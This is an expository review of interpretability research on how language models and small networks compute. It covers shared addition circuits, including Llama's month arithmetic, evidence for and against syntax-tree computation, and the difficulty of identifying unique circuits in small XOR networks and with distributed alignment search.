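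Exoo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the adder already works. With a working adder, fetching the correct number immediately lowers the error, so training strengthens the attention that fetches it. Their detailed analysis covers one trained model. A second run showed the same two jumps in accuracy, but at different times.

### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

In both of those experiments, the researchers designed a task around a possible shared adder. Feucht and colleagues looked for one in Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned from ordinary text. They asked it questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour time, such as "What month is six months after August?"

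There was good reason to expect a special method for months. Engels and colleagues had shown that language models represent the months as points on a circle, with December next to January. Small networks that add modulo a prime also place numbers on circles and add by rotating around them. A model could likewise start at August and move six of the twelve steps around the circle to February, without computing 14 or needing an extra step to pass December.

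Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out six months after August, Llama instead treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. They first found where the two inputs combine. At each layer, they used training to search the last token's residual stream for a few directions that hold the month, the number of months to add or the answer. They tested these directions by swapping the values along them between questions. For example, if the month from "six months after October" replaces the one in "two months after April", the answer should become December.

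Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month gave the predicted answer in 93% of cases, and swapping the number of months did so in 98%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the answer worked in 85% of cases. The same MLP also combined the inputs for weekdays, hours and plain sums. With plain sums, swapping either number worked in only 62–64% of cases, perhaps because the model had already begun to combine the two.

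Swapping answers between kinds of question was the more telling test. When the researchers patched the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months at layer 18, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. Across months, weekdays and hours, these swaps succeeded in at least 40% of cases.

In the other direction, patching the answer from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. If both count as correct, these swaps gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, and they never produced a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but after patching the model gave 3 for one and 15 for the other, which a position on a circle of twelve months can't distinguish. These results are probably not a product of the search, because Feucht and colleagues had trained it on each kind of question separately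 and never on swaps between them.

Llama does represent the months in a circle, but apparently not where the addition happens. Probes detected the circle at the word for the month in the question. At the last token, they detected no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18.

The model's mistakes also suggest that it computes an ordinary sum and then converts it to a month. It was always right when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% of the time when it had to count past December. If it added by moving around a circle of twelve months, both kinds of question would be equally easy. When the researchers patched its answer representations from the questions it got wrong into plain sums, the correct total appeared in 63% of cases, so the model makes many of its mistakes when converting the total to a month.

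### The shared neurons

The 28 addition neurons described earlier are all in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected them because their outputs lie largely along the directions that hold the answer to a plain sum. When they applied the same rule to the other tasks, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one neuron for hours. The addition neurons that the month and weekday tasks don't use have longer periods, which mainly help with larger totals.

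The researchers then removed either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in that MLP layer. For months, weekdays and hours, these figures cover questions that add at most one full cycle:

| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 neurons kept in the layer | The 28 neurons removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
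| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

The 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of the layer, but removing them hurt performance far more than removing all the others in the layer. All four tasks therefore rely on the same small group. Without them, the model still did much better than guessing, especially on hours, so other parts of the network must also contribute or be able to compensate for their loss.

Probes trained only on plain sums could also steer answers about months, which is good evidence for a shared representation. But this again took ten times the normal strength, and the results varied between questions. Steering worked well on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

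For weekdays, the swaps made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for either numbering. They also didn't study how the later layers turn 14 into February, or test whether other models use the same method.

### Why some networks reuse an adder

The double-sum networks and the transformers differ most obviously in how numbers reach the adder. In the double-sum networks, each pair of numbers had its own inputs and outputs, so sharing an adder required the network to learn a common form for both pairs. In a transformer, an attention head applies the same weights at every position and can copy a number from anywhere in the prompt. Exoo and colleagues' model and Llama both bring their two inputs to the last position, where one MLP can add them wherever they came from.

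Csordás and colleagues doubted that attention would solve the problem in general. A transformer can use one multiplier for both products in $a \times b + c \times d$, because it can compute them in the same layer. In $a \times b \times c$, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer with different weights. The questions about variables and months don't test this, because each needs only one addition.

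Transformers may also reuse only some of their weights across related questions. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers on school mathematics, including addition and subtraction, then learned masks that kept the weights needed for easy questions. With only those weights, the transformers did worse on hard questions that follow the same rules, so the hard questions depended partly on weights that the easy ones didn't need.

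The order and variety of training may also matter. The double-sum networks were trained on both sums from the start, with equally good data for each and plenty of spare weights, so they gained little from sharing. In Exoo and colleagues' model, a working adder already existed when the variable lookup developed. The same may be true of Llama, since a model that can already add needs only to convert months to numbers and back. Goodfire also suggests that a model with a limited number of weights and many tasks to learn benefits from reusing them. The experiment with shuffled digits fits this, because sharing increased once free weights ran short.

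Exoo and colleagues' model is even more likely to reuse a circuit, because it has only one MLP and produces every answer at the same position. Llama has 32 layers and many other neurons that could have learned to add months, so its shared adder is more surprising.

These explanations remain untested because the three experiments differ in several ways at once. A transformer trained on the double-sum task would show whether attention is enough to produce a shared adder. Training it on one sum before introducing the other would test whether the order of learning matters.

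## Whether networks compute syntax trees

To add months, a network only has to fetch two numbers and add them. An expression such as (2 + 3) × 4 is harder because the multiplication uses the result of the addition, and the brackets show which part comes first. Sentences also have parts inside parts, but usually nothing marks where each part begins and ends. A language model might work out those parts, or it might process the sentence in some simpler way.

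### What working on a tree involves

A syntax tree shows how the parts of a sentence or expression fit together. In "The key to the cabinets is lost", "the cabinets" is a unit, "to the cabinets" is a larger unit that contains it, and "the key to the cabinets" is the whole subject. In (2 + 3) × 4, the unit 2 + 3 is one of the two things to multiply. Brackets can show both trees:

- ] [is lost]]
- [[2 + 3] × 4]

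A network that works on a tree has to combine the parts of each unit before it uses the unit. It adds 2 + 3 before multiplying the result, and it determines that the whole subject is singular before choosing between "is" and "are". Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, point out that a unit's representation then depends only on what is inside the unit, just as 2 + 3 equals 5 regardless of what surrounds it.

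Choosing the correct verb form is weak evidence that a network computes a syntax tree, because simpler methods can also work. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong verb, "are", but agreeing with the first noun gives the right one, "is". A network could store whether the likely subject is singular or plural as a yes-or-no value, called a flag, and carry it to the verb.

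### Reading trees out of activations

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for trees that link words directly in ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018. In the example, "is" links to "key", "key" to "to", and "to" to "cabinets". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "key" is one link from "is", while "cabinets" is three links away even though it is right next to "is" in the sentence.

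Their probe tests whether distances between activations match distances in the tree:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's vector for word $i$, and $B$ is a matrix that the probe learns from sentences parsed by people, so that the squared distance between two transformed word vectors is as close as possible to the number of links between the words in the tree. Squared distances suit trees because, if every link were a step of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, the squared distance between any two words would equal the number of links between them, by Pythagoras' theorem. Joining the words so that the total length is as small as possible then recovers the tree. A second probe estimates each word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector, which gives the links a direction.

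Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for simple baselines. An accompanying blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, describes a small test on BERT with increasing numbers of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe placed the subject and verb close together even when the verb was wrongly plural, so it wasn't just matching words by grammatical number. It got other links wrong, for instance by attaching "the" to a verb.

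A probe's success shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The probe may also rely on meaning. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", a reader who knows that chefs cook could guess that "chef" is the subject of "was". *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Maudslay and Cotterell tested such probes on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless, and found that the probes performed significantly worse.

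Murty and colleagues looked for trees without using a probe or hand-parsed sentences. They computed a vector for every stretch of words twice, once normally and once with attention to the rest of the sentence mostly blocked, then built the tree whose units changed least between the two versions. They applied this to eight small transformers trained on three tasks, such as turning questions about geography into formal queries. Seven of the eight became more tree-like during training, and on two of the tasks their trees came closer to the correct ones. But when they trained similar networks to fill in missing words, which is closer to how language models learn, the trees did not come closer to the correct ones. That experiment used little training data, so the result may not hold for larger models.

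### Models trained on artificial grammars

Artificial languages remove the clues that meaning gives about syntax, and their designers know the correct tree for every string. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a short sequence of symbols. Generating a string means starting from a root symbol and applying rules until only symbols that appear in the text remain.

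Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks the size of GPT-2 small on strings from such grammars. Their hardest grammars have seven levels and only three symbols at each level below the root. The strings are typically 200 to 350 symbols long and hard to parse, because a short stretch can often belong to several units. The training data contained only the strings, without their trees, yet the networks learned to generate new strings that mostly obeyed the rules.

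Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes on the last layer to predict which unit each symbol belongs to at every level of the tree. These are the results for the hardest grammar:

| Network | Lowest units | Next level up | Middle | Next level up | Just below the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 100% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
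| GPT-2 variant with fixed attention | 100% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa, trained to fill in missing symbols | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Untrained network | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

With three symbols per level, guessing would be right about a third of the time. The probe does better than that even on an untrained network, and much better on trained ones. In the GPT-2 networks, the information about a unit is also mostly at the unit's last symbol, where a network that reads from left to right can first determine that the unit is complete.

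The attention patterns suggested that the networks might build the tree by dynamic programming, the standard way to parse such strings. After subtracting the average attention for each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the last symbol of a unit attends most to the last symbols of neighbouring units. Dynamic programming needs the same connections because it stores which stretches can form which units, then joins neighbouring stretches into larger ones.

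For example, one of the grammars has units that can be labeled A, B and C. A can be 121, B can be 12, and C can be A followed by B. In the string 12112, the first three symbols can form an A and the last two a B, so all five can form a C. The network can record the C only at the fifth symbol, where it needs the information that an A ended at the third. The fifth symbol should therefore attend to the third.

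Allen-Zhu and Li regard this as strong evidence for something like dynamic programming, but their own comparison networks weaken the case. In the variant with fixed attention, each head averages over the same number of preceding symbols every time, so it can't attend selectively to the ends of units. Yet this variant encodes the tree about as well as the best network. On the hardest grammar, its predictions were about four times closer to the true probabilities than standard GPT-2's, though 2.6 times further off than those of the network with relative positions. Attention to the ends of units may explain the remaining gap, but most of the ability doesn't depend on it. A more direct test would be to remove that attention from a trained network and check which predictions fail.

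Zhao and colleagues approached the question from the other side and asked what a network that parses would have to look like. They used the inside-outside algorithm, which works with grammars whose rules have probabilities. The inside step computes the probability $I_A(i,j)$ that a unit of type $A$ produces exactly words $i$ to $j$, by adding up every way to split the stretch in two:

$$I_A(i,j)=\sum_{m=i}^{j-1}\ \sum_{B,\,C} P(A\to B\,C)\, I_B(i,m)\, I_C(m+1,j)$$

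Here $m$ is the last word of the first part, and $P(A\to B\,C)$ is the probability that the grammar replaces $A$ with $B$ and $C$. The calculation starts with single words and then moves to longer stretches, so the values for a unit's parts are known before the unit's own value is calculated. The outside step then works down from the whole sentence to measure how well each unit fits its surroundings. The product of the two values is a score for how likely the stretch is to be a unit of that type in the sentence.

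"Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?" proved that a transformer can run the inside-outside algorithm, and that no method predicts missing words better on text generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar. For an English grammar with 1,600 unit types and a 25-word sentence, running the algorithm exactly takes about 50 layers with 1,600 attention heads each, whereas BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Tracking only the 20 most common types of phrase reduces the number of heads to 20 per layer, and a learned compression that uses correlations between those types reduces it to 15. The parsing score then falls from about 79 to 71 out of 100, compared with less than 40 for a naive baseline. The network still needs two layers for every word in the sentence.

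Zhao and colleagues also trained BERT-style networks on text generated by a grammar of English. Probes recovered reasonable trees, as well as values that correlate with the algorithm's probabilities. The text had no meaning that could have helped, which answers the objection from nonsense sentences. But the optimality proof concerns the predictions, which a network could reach by other steps. DeBERTa's weak results near the root also show that a network trained to fill in missing symbols doesn't always learn the whole tree. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that in their long strings, a missing symbol's nearest neighbours are usually enough to identify it.

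### How many layers parsing needs

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a tree can be arbitrarily deep. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, explain that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't even decide for every context-free grammar whether a string obeys it. They proved that two additions remove this limit. Looping runs some of the layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer strings. Padding adds blank tokens at the end, which give the network extra positions to work in. For a string of length $N$, the requirements grow as follows:

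| Kind of grammar | Repetitions | Blank tokens | Blank tokens when the length doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | $\log N$ | $N^6$ | 64 times as many |
| Every string has at most one tree | $\log^2 N$ | $N^3$ | 8 times as many |
| At most one tree, and no rule branches into two units | $\log N$ | $N^2$ | 4 times as many |

The number of repetitions grows slowly because the network can cut any tree into pieces of roughly equal size, work on all the pieces at once and join the results, instead of climbing the tree one level at a time. The drawback is that the network needs padding, because it can't determine in advance where to cut and has to try every possibility in parallel. In experiments, looping and padding improved accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points on the harder languages.

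Ordinary language models may still be able to parse English, because this limit concerns strings of unlimited length. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied grammars whose trees have a fixed depth. This is a reasonable simplification for natural language, since people rarely nest clauses deeply. They constructed transformers for these grammars whose number of layers grows only in proportion to the depth of the tree. Attention in these transformers depends only on position, which is consistent with the good results of Allen-Zhu and Li's network with fixed attention. However, the number of neurons grows with the number of possible tree shapes.

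### Carrying the subject's number to the verb

Theory therefore allows a language model to compute trees for ordinary sentences, and only experiments on the models can show whether it does. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced how Pythia-70M, a very small open model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used learned features from sparse autoencoders and four kinds of sentence:

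| Kind of sentence | Example | Verb to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, the researchers described a circuit of 86 nodes with two routes. In the first, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. The second begins the same way, but features that detect the boundary of a clause or phrase then move the information to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, because the researchers kept it small enough to label by hand.

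The boundary features are the most tree-like part of the circuit, since they respond to the edges of units. But nothing in the circuit combines "the athlete that the managers like" into one unit. The comparison between circuits is also evidence against a general tree operation. A network that used the tree would find the subject of any clause in the same way. In Pythia-70M, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase overlapped heavily, but they shared less with the circuits for simple sentences and for verbs inside the relative clause. In the latter two cases the subject comes right before the verb, so the split between circuits seems to depend on whether other words separate the subject from the verb.

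Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a much smaller circuit in Pythia-1B. It consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. For "The keys to the cabinet", it works in three steps:

1. At "keys", ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 become active. They respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words.
2. At "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb, a head in layer 13 fetches this information, partly from "keys" and partly from "to".
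3. Eight neurons in the next two layers adjust the verb. Three favour the correct form, and five work against it.

To test the circuit, Yao and colleagues measured the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb form's probability to the wrong form's. It averaged 3.48, which makes the right form about 32 times as likely. Setting the circuit's activations to their averages lowered it to 0.76, which makes the right form about twice as likely. Using activations from the sentence with the opposite subject lowered it to −2.29, which makes the wrong form about ten times as likely. These effects are 78% and 83% of the largest possible changes. Replacing the activations of all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, gave only 83% and 88%.

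The head's output looks very much like a flag. It has 256 dimensions, but changing it along a single direction had as much effect as changing the whole output, and changing the other 255 dimensions had almost none. The flag also has the same format in different kinds of sentences. When the researchers moved the circuit's activations from sentences with relative clauses into sentences like "The key to the cabinet", the verb changed at least as reliably as when the activations came from sentences of the same kind.

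A tree could still determine which noun sets the flag. The researchers specified the subject's position themselves, and their pairs of sentences differed only in the subject's number, so swapping activations within a pair can't show how the head selects the subject rather than "cabinets". Yao and colleagues think the circuit only transports the subject's number, which the first MLP layer may construct.

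Two further results suggest that the model doesn't follow the tree strictly. The finished model chose correctly for both sentences in 94.8% of pairs, and its errors occurred where the other noun had the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets". These errors show that the wrong noun has some influence, but they don't rule out a tree, since people make them too. Adding an adverb also disrupted the circuit. In sentences like "The key to the cabinet probably", swapping the circuit's activations had only 42% of the possible effect, and the model still preferred the original verb. Since the model handled agreement as accurately in these sentences as in those without an adverb, other components must have contributed more. The adverb leaves the relation between subject and verb unchanged, so a circuit for that relation should still have worked. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight output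 neurons work only straight after a noun phrase.

The circuit also changed during training without a matching change in behaviour. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model already got 99.0% of pairs right, but two heads in the last layer carried the information, and controlling half of the effect took about 555 neurons at the subject. By the end of training, about 31 neurons were enough. Ten smaller Pythia models also succeeded early, and in most of them the circuit later shrank too.

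### Sentences that separate a flag from a tree

The best test would be a subject whose number differs from that of every noun in it. "The door and the window" takes "are", although both nouns are singular. The ten plural detectors should not activate for this subject, so a network would need something else to get the verb right. A rule that "and" makes the subject plural would work here but fail on "The door between the kitchen and the hall", which takes "is". Only the structure of the phrase distinguishes the two cases. Neither the four kinds of sentence used by Marks and colleagues nor the templates used by Yao and colleagues include subjects like "The door and the window".

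Nested clauses test how many singular-or-plural flags the network can keep separate. "The key that the guards carry is lost" needs two, one for "carry" and one for "is". "The key that the guards whom the king trusts carry is lost" needs three, and the network has to use them in the reverse of the order it stored them. A network with a few separate flags could pass these tests up to a certain depth. If it computed syntax trees, the same components should handle every level of nesting.

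Garden-path sentences allow a more direct comparison, because the same words fit two trees. The opening "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which means that the politician signed the bill, or with "was", which makes the bill the subject of a new clause. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studied which features in Pythia-70M make one continuation more likely than the other. The model was sensitive to the structure. Replacing "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, made the comma more likely, and replacing it with "arrived", which can't take one, made "was" more likely.

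Many of the features Hanna and Mueller found concern syntax. Some respond to the ends of subordinate clauses, and others to objects or the subjects of embedded clauses. The remaining features detect words such as "the" or reflect irrelevant cues. Most active features supported one reading of the sentence, but some supported the other, so the model gives weight to both instead of committing to a single tree. They also found that models don't reuse these features to answer follow-up questions about the sentence. This is evidence against a stored tree that later computations use, but not against a tree that the model uses only to predict the next word.

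The circuits are far from complete. For sentences like the one about the politician, the 65 selected features had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning they produced about three and a half times the full model's preference. Features outside the circuit must normally reduce that preference. For a second kind of sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song", 155 features had a faithfulness of only 0.20.

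A third group of experiments concerns filler-gap dependencies. In "What did the guard open?", the word "what" is the filler, and the gap is the empty place after "open" where an object would normally be. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) searched Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters for a single direction that makes the model predict a gap, and reports that different English constructions share structure. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same method on a model trained on little text and represents the whole dependency as one yes-or-no variable, whether a filler is present. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to seven languages.

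A search for one direction can only find a flag, so finding one is little evidence about whether the model also has a tree. A sentence with two fillers would be a better test. In "Which lock is this key hard to turn in?", "this key" fills the gap after "turn", and "which lock" fills the one after "in". A flag that only marks the presence of a filler would switch off after the first gap, and the model would then predict another noun after "in". To get the sentence right, the model has to track both fillers and which gap each one fills.

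### Evaluating expressions from the inside out

Nested expressions are a cleaner test than sentences because the correct order of steps is known and there is no shortcut like agreeing with the first noun. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that evaluates logical expressions built from 1 (true), 0 (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ∼ (not). It has 280 parameters and one layer, which it applies repeatedly.

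On each pass, it first finds the deepest units by counting brackets. From the left, an opening bracket adds 1 and a closing bracket subtracts 1. From the right, it is the other way round. A token belongs to a deepest unit if either count reaches the highest value in the expression. For ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼ 0)), this gives:

| Token | ( | ( | 1 | ∨ | 0 | ) | ∧ | ( | ∼ | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
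| Count from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Count from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| In a deepest unit | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The gap at ∧ separates the two deepest units, (1 ∨ 0) and (∼ 0). Within each unit, attention gathers the values at the operator's position, and an MLP looks up the result in what is effectively a truth table. The result replaces the unit, and the rest of the expression stays the same. After one pass the expression is (1 ∧ 1), and after two it is 1. The network stops when no brackets remain.

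Ito and colleagues proved that each pass evaluates all the deepest units correctly and lowers the depth by one, so an expression of depth $d$ takes exactly $d$ passes, whatever its length. The proof assumes that the expression is fully bracketed and that the order of the parts within a unit doesn't matter, which excludes operations such as subtraction. The proof applies to the network whose weights they designed, except for the lookup step, which they trained on the complete truth table.

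In separate experiments, networks of the same design started from random weights and trained on expressions of depth 1 and 2 in logic, arithmetic modulo 10 and ListOps, a task with nested operations such as taking the largest number in a list. Training succeeded in all ten runs for arithmetic and in nine of ten for each of the others. The trained networks got every test expression right at depths 3 to 30, including some with more than 41,000 tokens. They had learned exactly the intended rule for counting brackets, though their attention weights often differed from the hand-set ones. The tests used a sample of 100 expressions at each depth, whereas the proof covers all expressions.

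However, the design already includes much of the procedure: the running counts, the restriction of attention to one unit at a time and the rule for stopping. The model had to learn which tokens raise or lower the count, which tokens should attend to each other and what each operation does. More standard transformers that also loop their layers didn't learn the built-in parts on their own. With the same training, those that learned depths 1 and 2 got only 50–61% of logical expressions right at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%, even though the researchers told them how many passes to make.

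The brackets also show the tree's structure, so the network only has to count them. Ito and colleagues point out that without brackets the network would have to infer the structure, which their proof doesn't cover. A language model reading "The door between the kitchen and the hall" has to do this before it can combine the parts of the phrase.

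## A network small enough to list every circuit

Ito and colleagues knew how their logic network worked because they chose its weights. With a trained network, researchers have to infer the procedure from tests, and several incompatible explanations may pass. An explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. In very small networks, researchers can check this by listing every possible circuit.

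### Two routes to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of the problem. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.) A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals the input.

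A circuit for this behaviour could contain A, B, both or neither, with every node outside the circuit fixed at 0:

| Circuit | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for normal inputs show the usual test of faithfulness, which three of the four circuits pass. Removing one node at a time doesn't help identify the complete circuit, because each node backs up the other, like the heads that delivered the borrow in the six-digit model that adds and subtracts. Preferring the smallest circuit is worse, because it rules out the pair, the only complete description, and leaves a tie between A and B. No measure of simplicity can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

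The last two columns do reveal both nodes. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. This is ordinary activation patching, since A is 1 whenever the input is 1. Patching in the other direction, by copying A's 0 into a run with input 1, doesn't change the output, because B is still 1.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination, and the remedy is to test more interventions. Each new intervention can rule out explanations that perfectly fitted the earlier results, but can't add any. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network, where a second route may operate only in some contexts, is an unsolved problem.

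### Every circuit for XOR

Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in small networks that had learned XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. One way to compute XOR is to work out "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1" separately, then check that both statements are true.

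They started with circuits, listing every possible subset of neurons and connections and running each one with everything else removed. Eighty-five of these circuits got every answer right. These 85 overlap, since the full network is one of them and contains all the others.

For each of the 85 circuits, they then looked for a logic gate that each neuron might compute. Working layer by layer, they checked whether a cutoff could divide a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron acts as a logic gate on its inputs. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

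Another XOR network in the paper has a first-layer neuron that can be read in two ways. The neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1 and least active when both are 1. If it counts as on above a low cutoff, it computes "not both", and if the cutoff is high, it computes "neither". A second neuron behaves similarly, so the circuit makes sense with either neuron read as "not both" and the other as "neither". Part of this ambiguity comes from treating each neuron as only on or off. Describing each one as a rough count of the 1s would fit without a cutoff.

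Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms. There are 56 ways to write XOR using "and", "or" and "not" within the depth that these networks allow. For a given formula, they tried assigning its intermediate values to every possible group of neurons, then swapped activations between runs. An assignment, or mapping, passed only if every swap produced the output that the formula implies, which is an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. In the main example, they tested two formulas and found 159 mappings that passed, including some for each formula, so the tests could not identify which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

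Some of these differences are superficial. In the other XOR network, 12 mappings passed, spread over four of the 56 formulas. Two of the formulas use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron stands for "both" or "not both", which is the same information with 0 and 1 exchanged. But the mappings also differ in which of two neurons stands for "at least one", so they locate the computation in different places.

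### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit search skipped circuits that kept most of the network, so the true circuit totals are higher. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

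By contrast, the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates a network was trained on at once rose from one to four, then showed no clear change up to six. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity. Language models have far more neurons than these networks but also far more tasks, so the two trends don't show which effect would be larger.

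Training the networks to a much lower error barely reduced the ambiguity. Slightly fewer algorithms passed, but each still had about as many mappings. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, training a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST image collection. They couldn't list all its circuits, so they searched only its last few layers, which are as small as the XOR network, using the activations that real images produce. These layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of them to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. Using real images therefore didn't remove the ambiguity, but the part they searched was tiny, so the result shows little about wide layers.

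### Dormant pathways

A language model has too many groups of neurons to test them all, so researchers often use training to find the directions that hold a variable, as Feucht and colleagues did in Llama 3.1 8B. A common method is distributed alignment search (DAS). Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that swapping activations along such a direction can have the expected effect through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

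Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden units. The third carries the number to the output. The first also holds the number, but nothing reads it. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Suppose a researcher patches from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along a direction that combines the first two units equally:

| Hidden unit | Weight in the output | Run on 1 | Run on 5 | Run on 1 after the patch |
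|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as it would if the patch had replaced the number in the third unit, although that unit still holds 1. The first unit supplies the difference between the two runs, and the second turns that difference into a change in the output. Patching either unit alone would not change the output.

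Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model read sentences that mention Mary and John and end with John giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order in which the two names first appear, once in an MLP layer and once in the residual stream. The figures show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% removes the preference and more than 100% reverses it:

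| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing it along one direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of this reduction disappeared when the researchers took out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. Those weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the layer's output. In the residual stream, the effect remained after the same test.

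In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They consider the MLP patch a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues think the model's preference is a better measure than its answer, because several components usually share a signal, and three components with this much effect would together change the answer.

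Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts would reject the third unit in the toy network, even though that unit plainly carries the number. Removing the disconnected part lowers the patch's output from 5 to 1.8. This happens because the remaining direction is shorter than the original, and rescaling it to full length restores the output to 5, which weakens the objection. But rescaling also restores the output for the suspect direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network.

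Another argument is that both explanations of the toy network could be right, much as $x - x + x$ contains two copies of $x$. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because a change of coordinates turns the suspect direction into the one that carries the signal. But in a transformer, the same change would have to mix the activations of different components. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would hold a hidden copy of the signal that normally cancels out.

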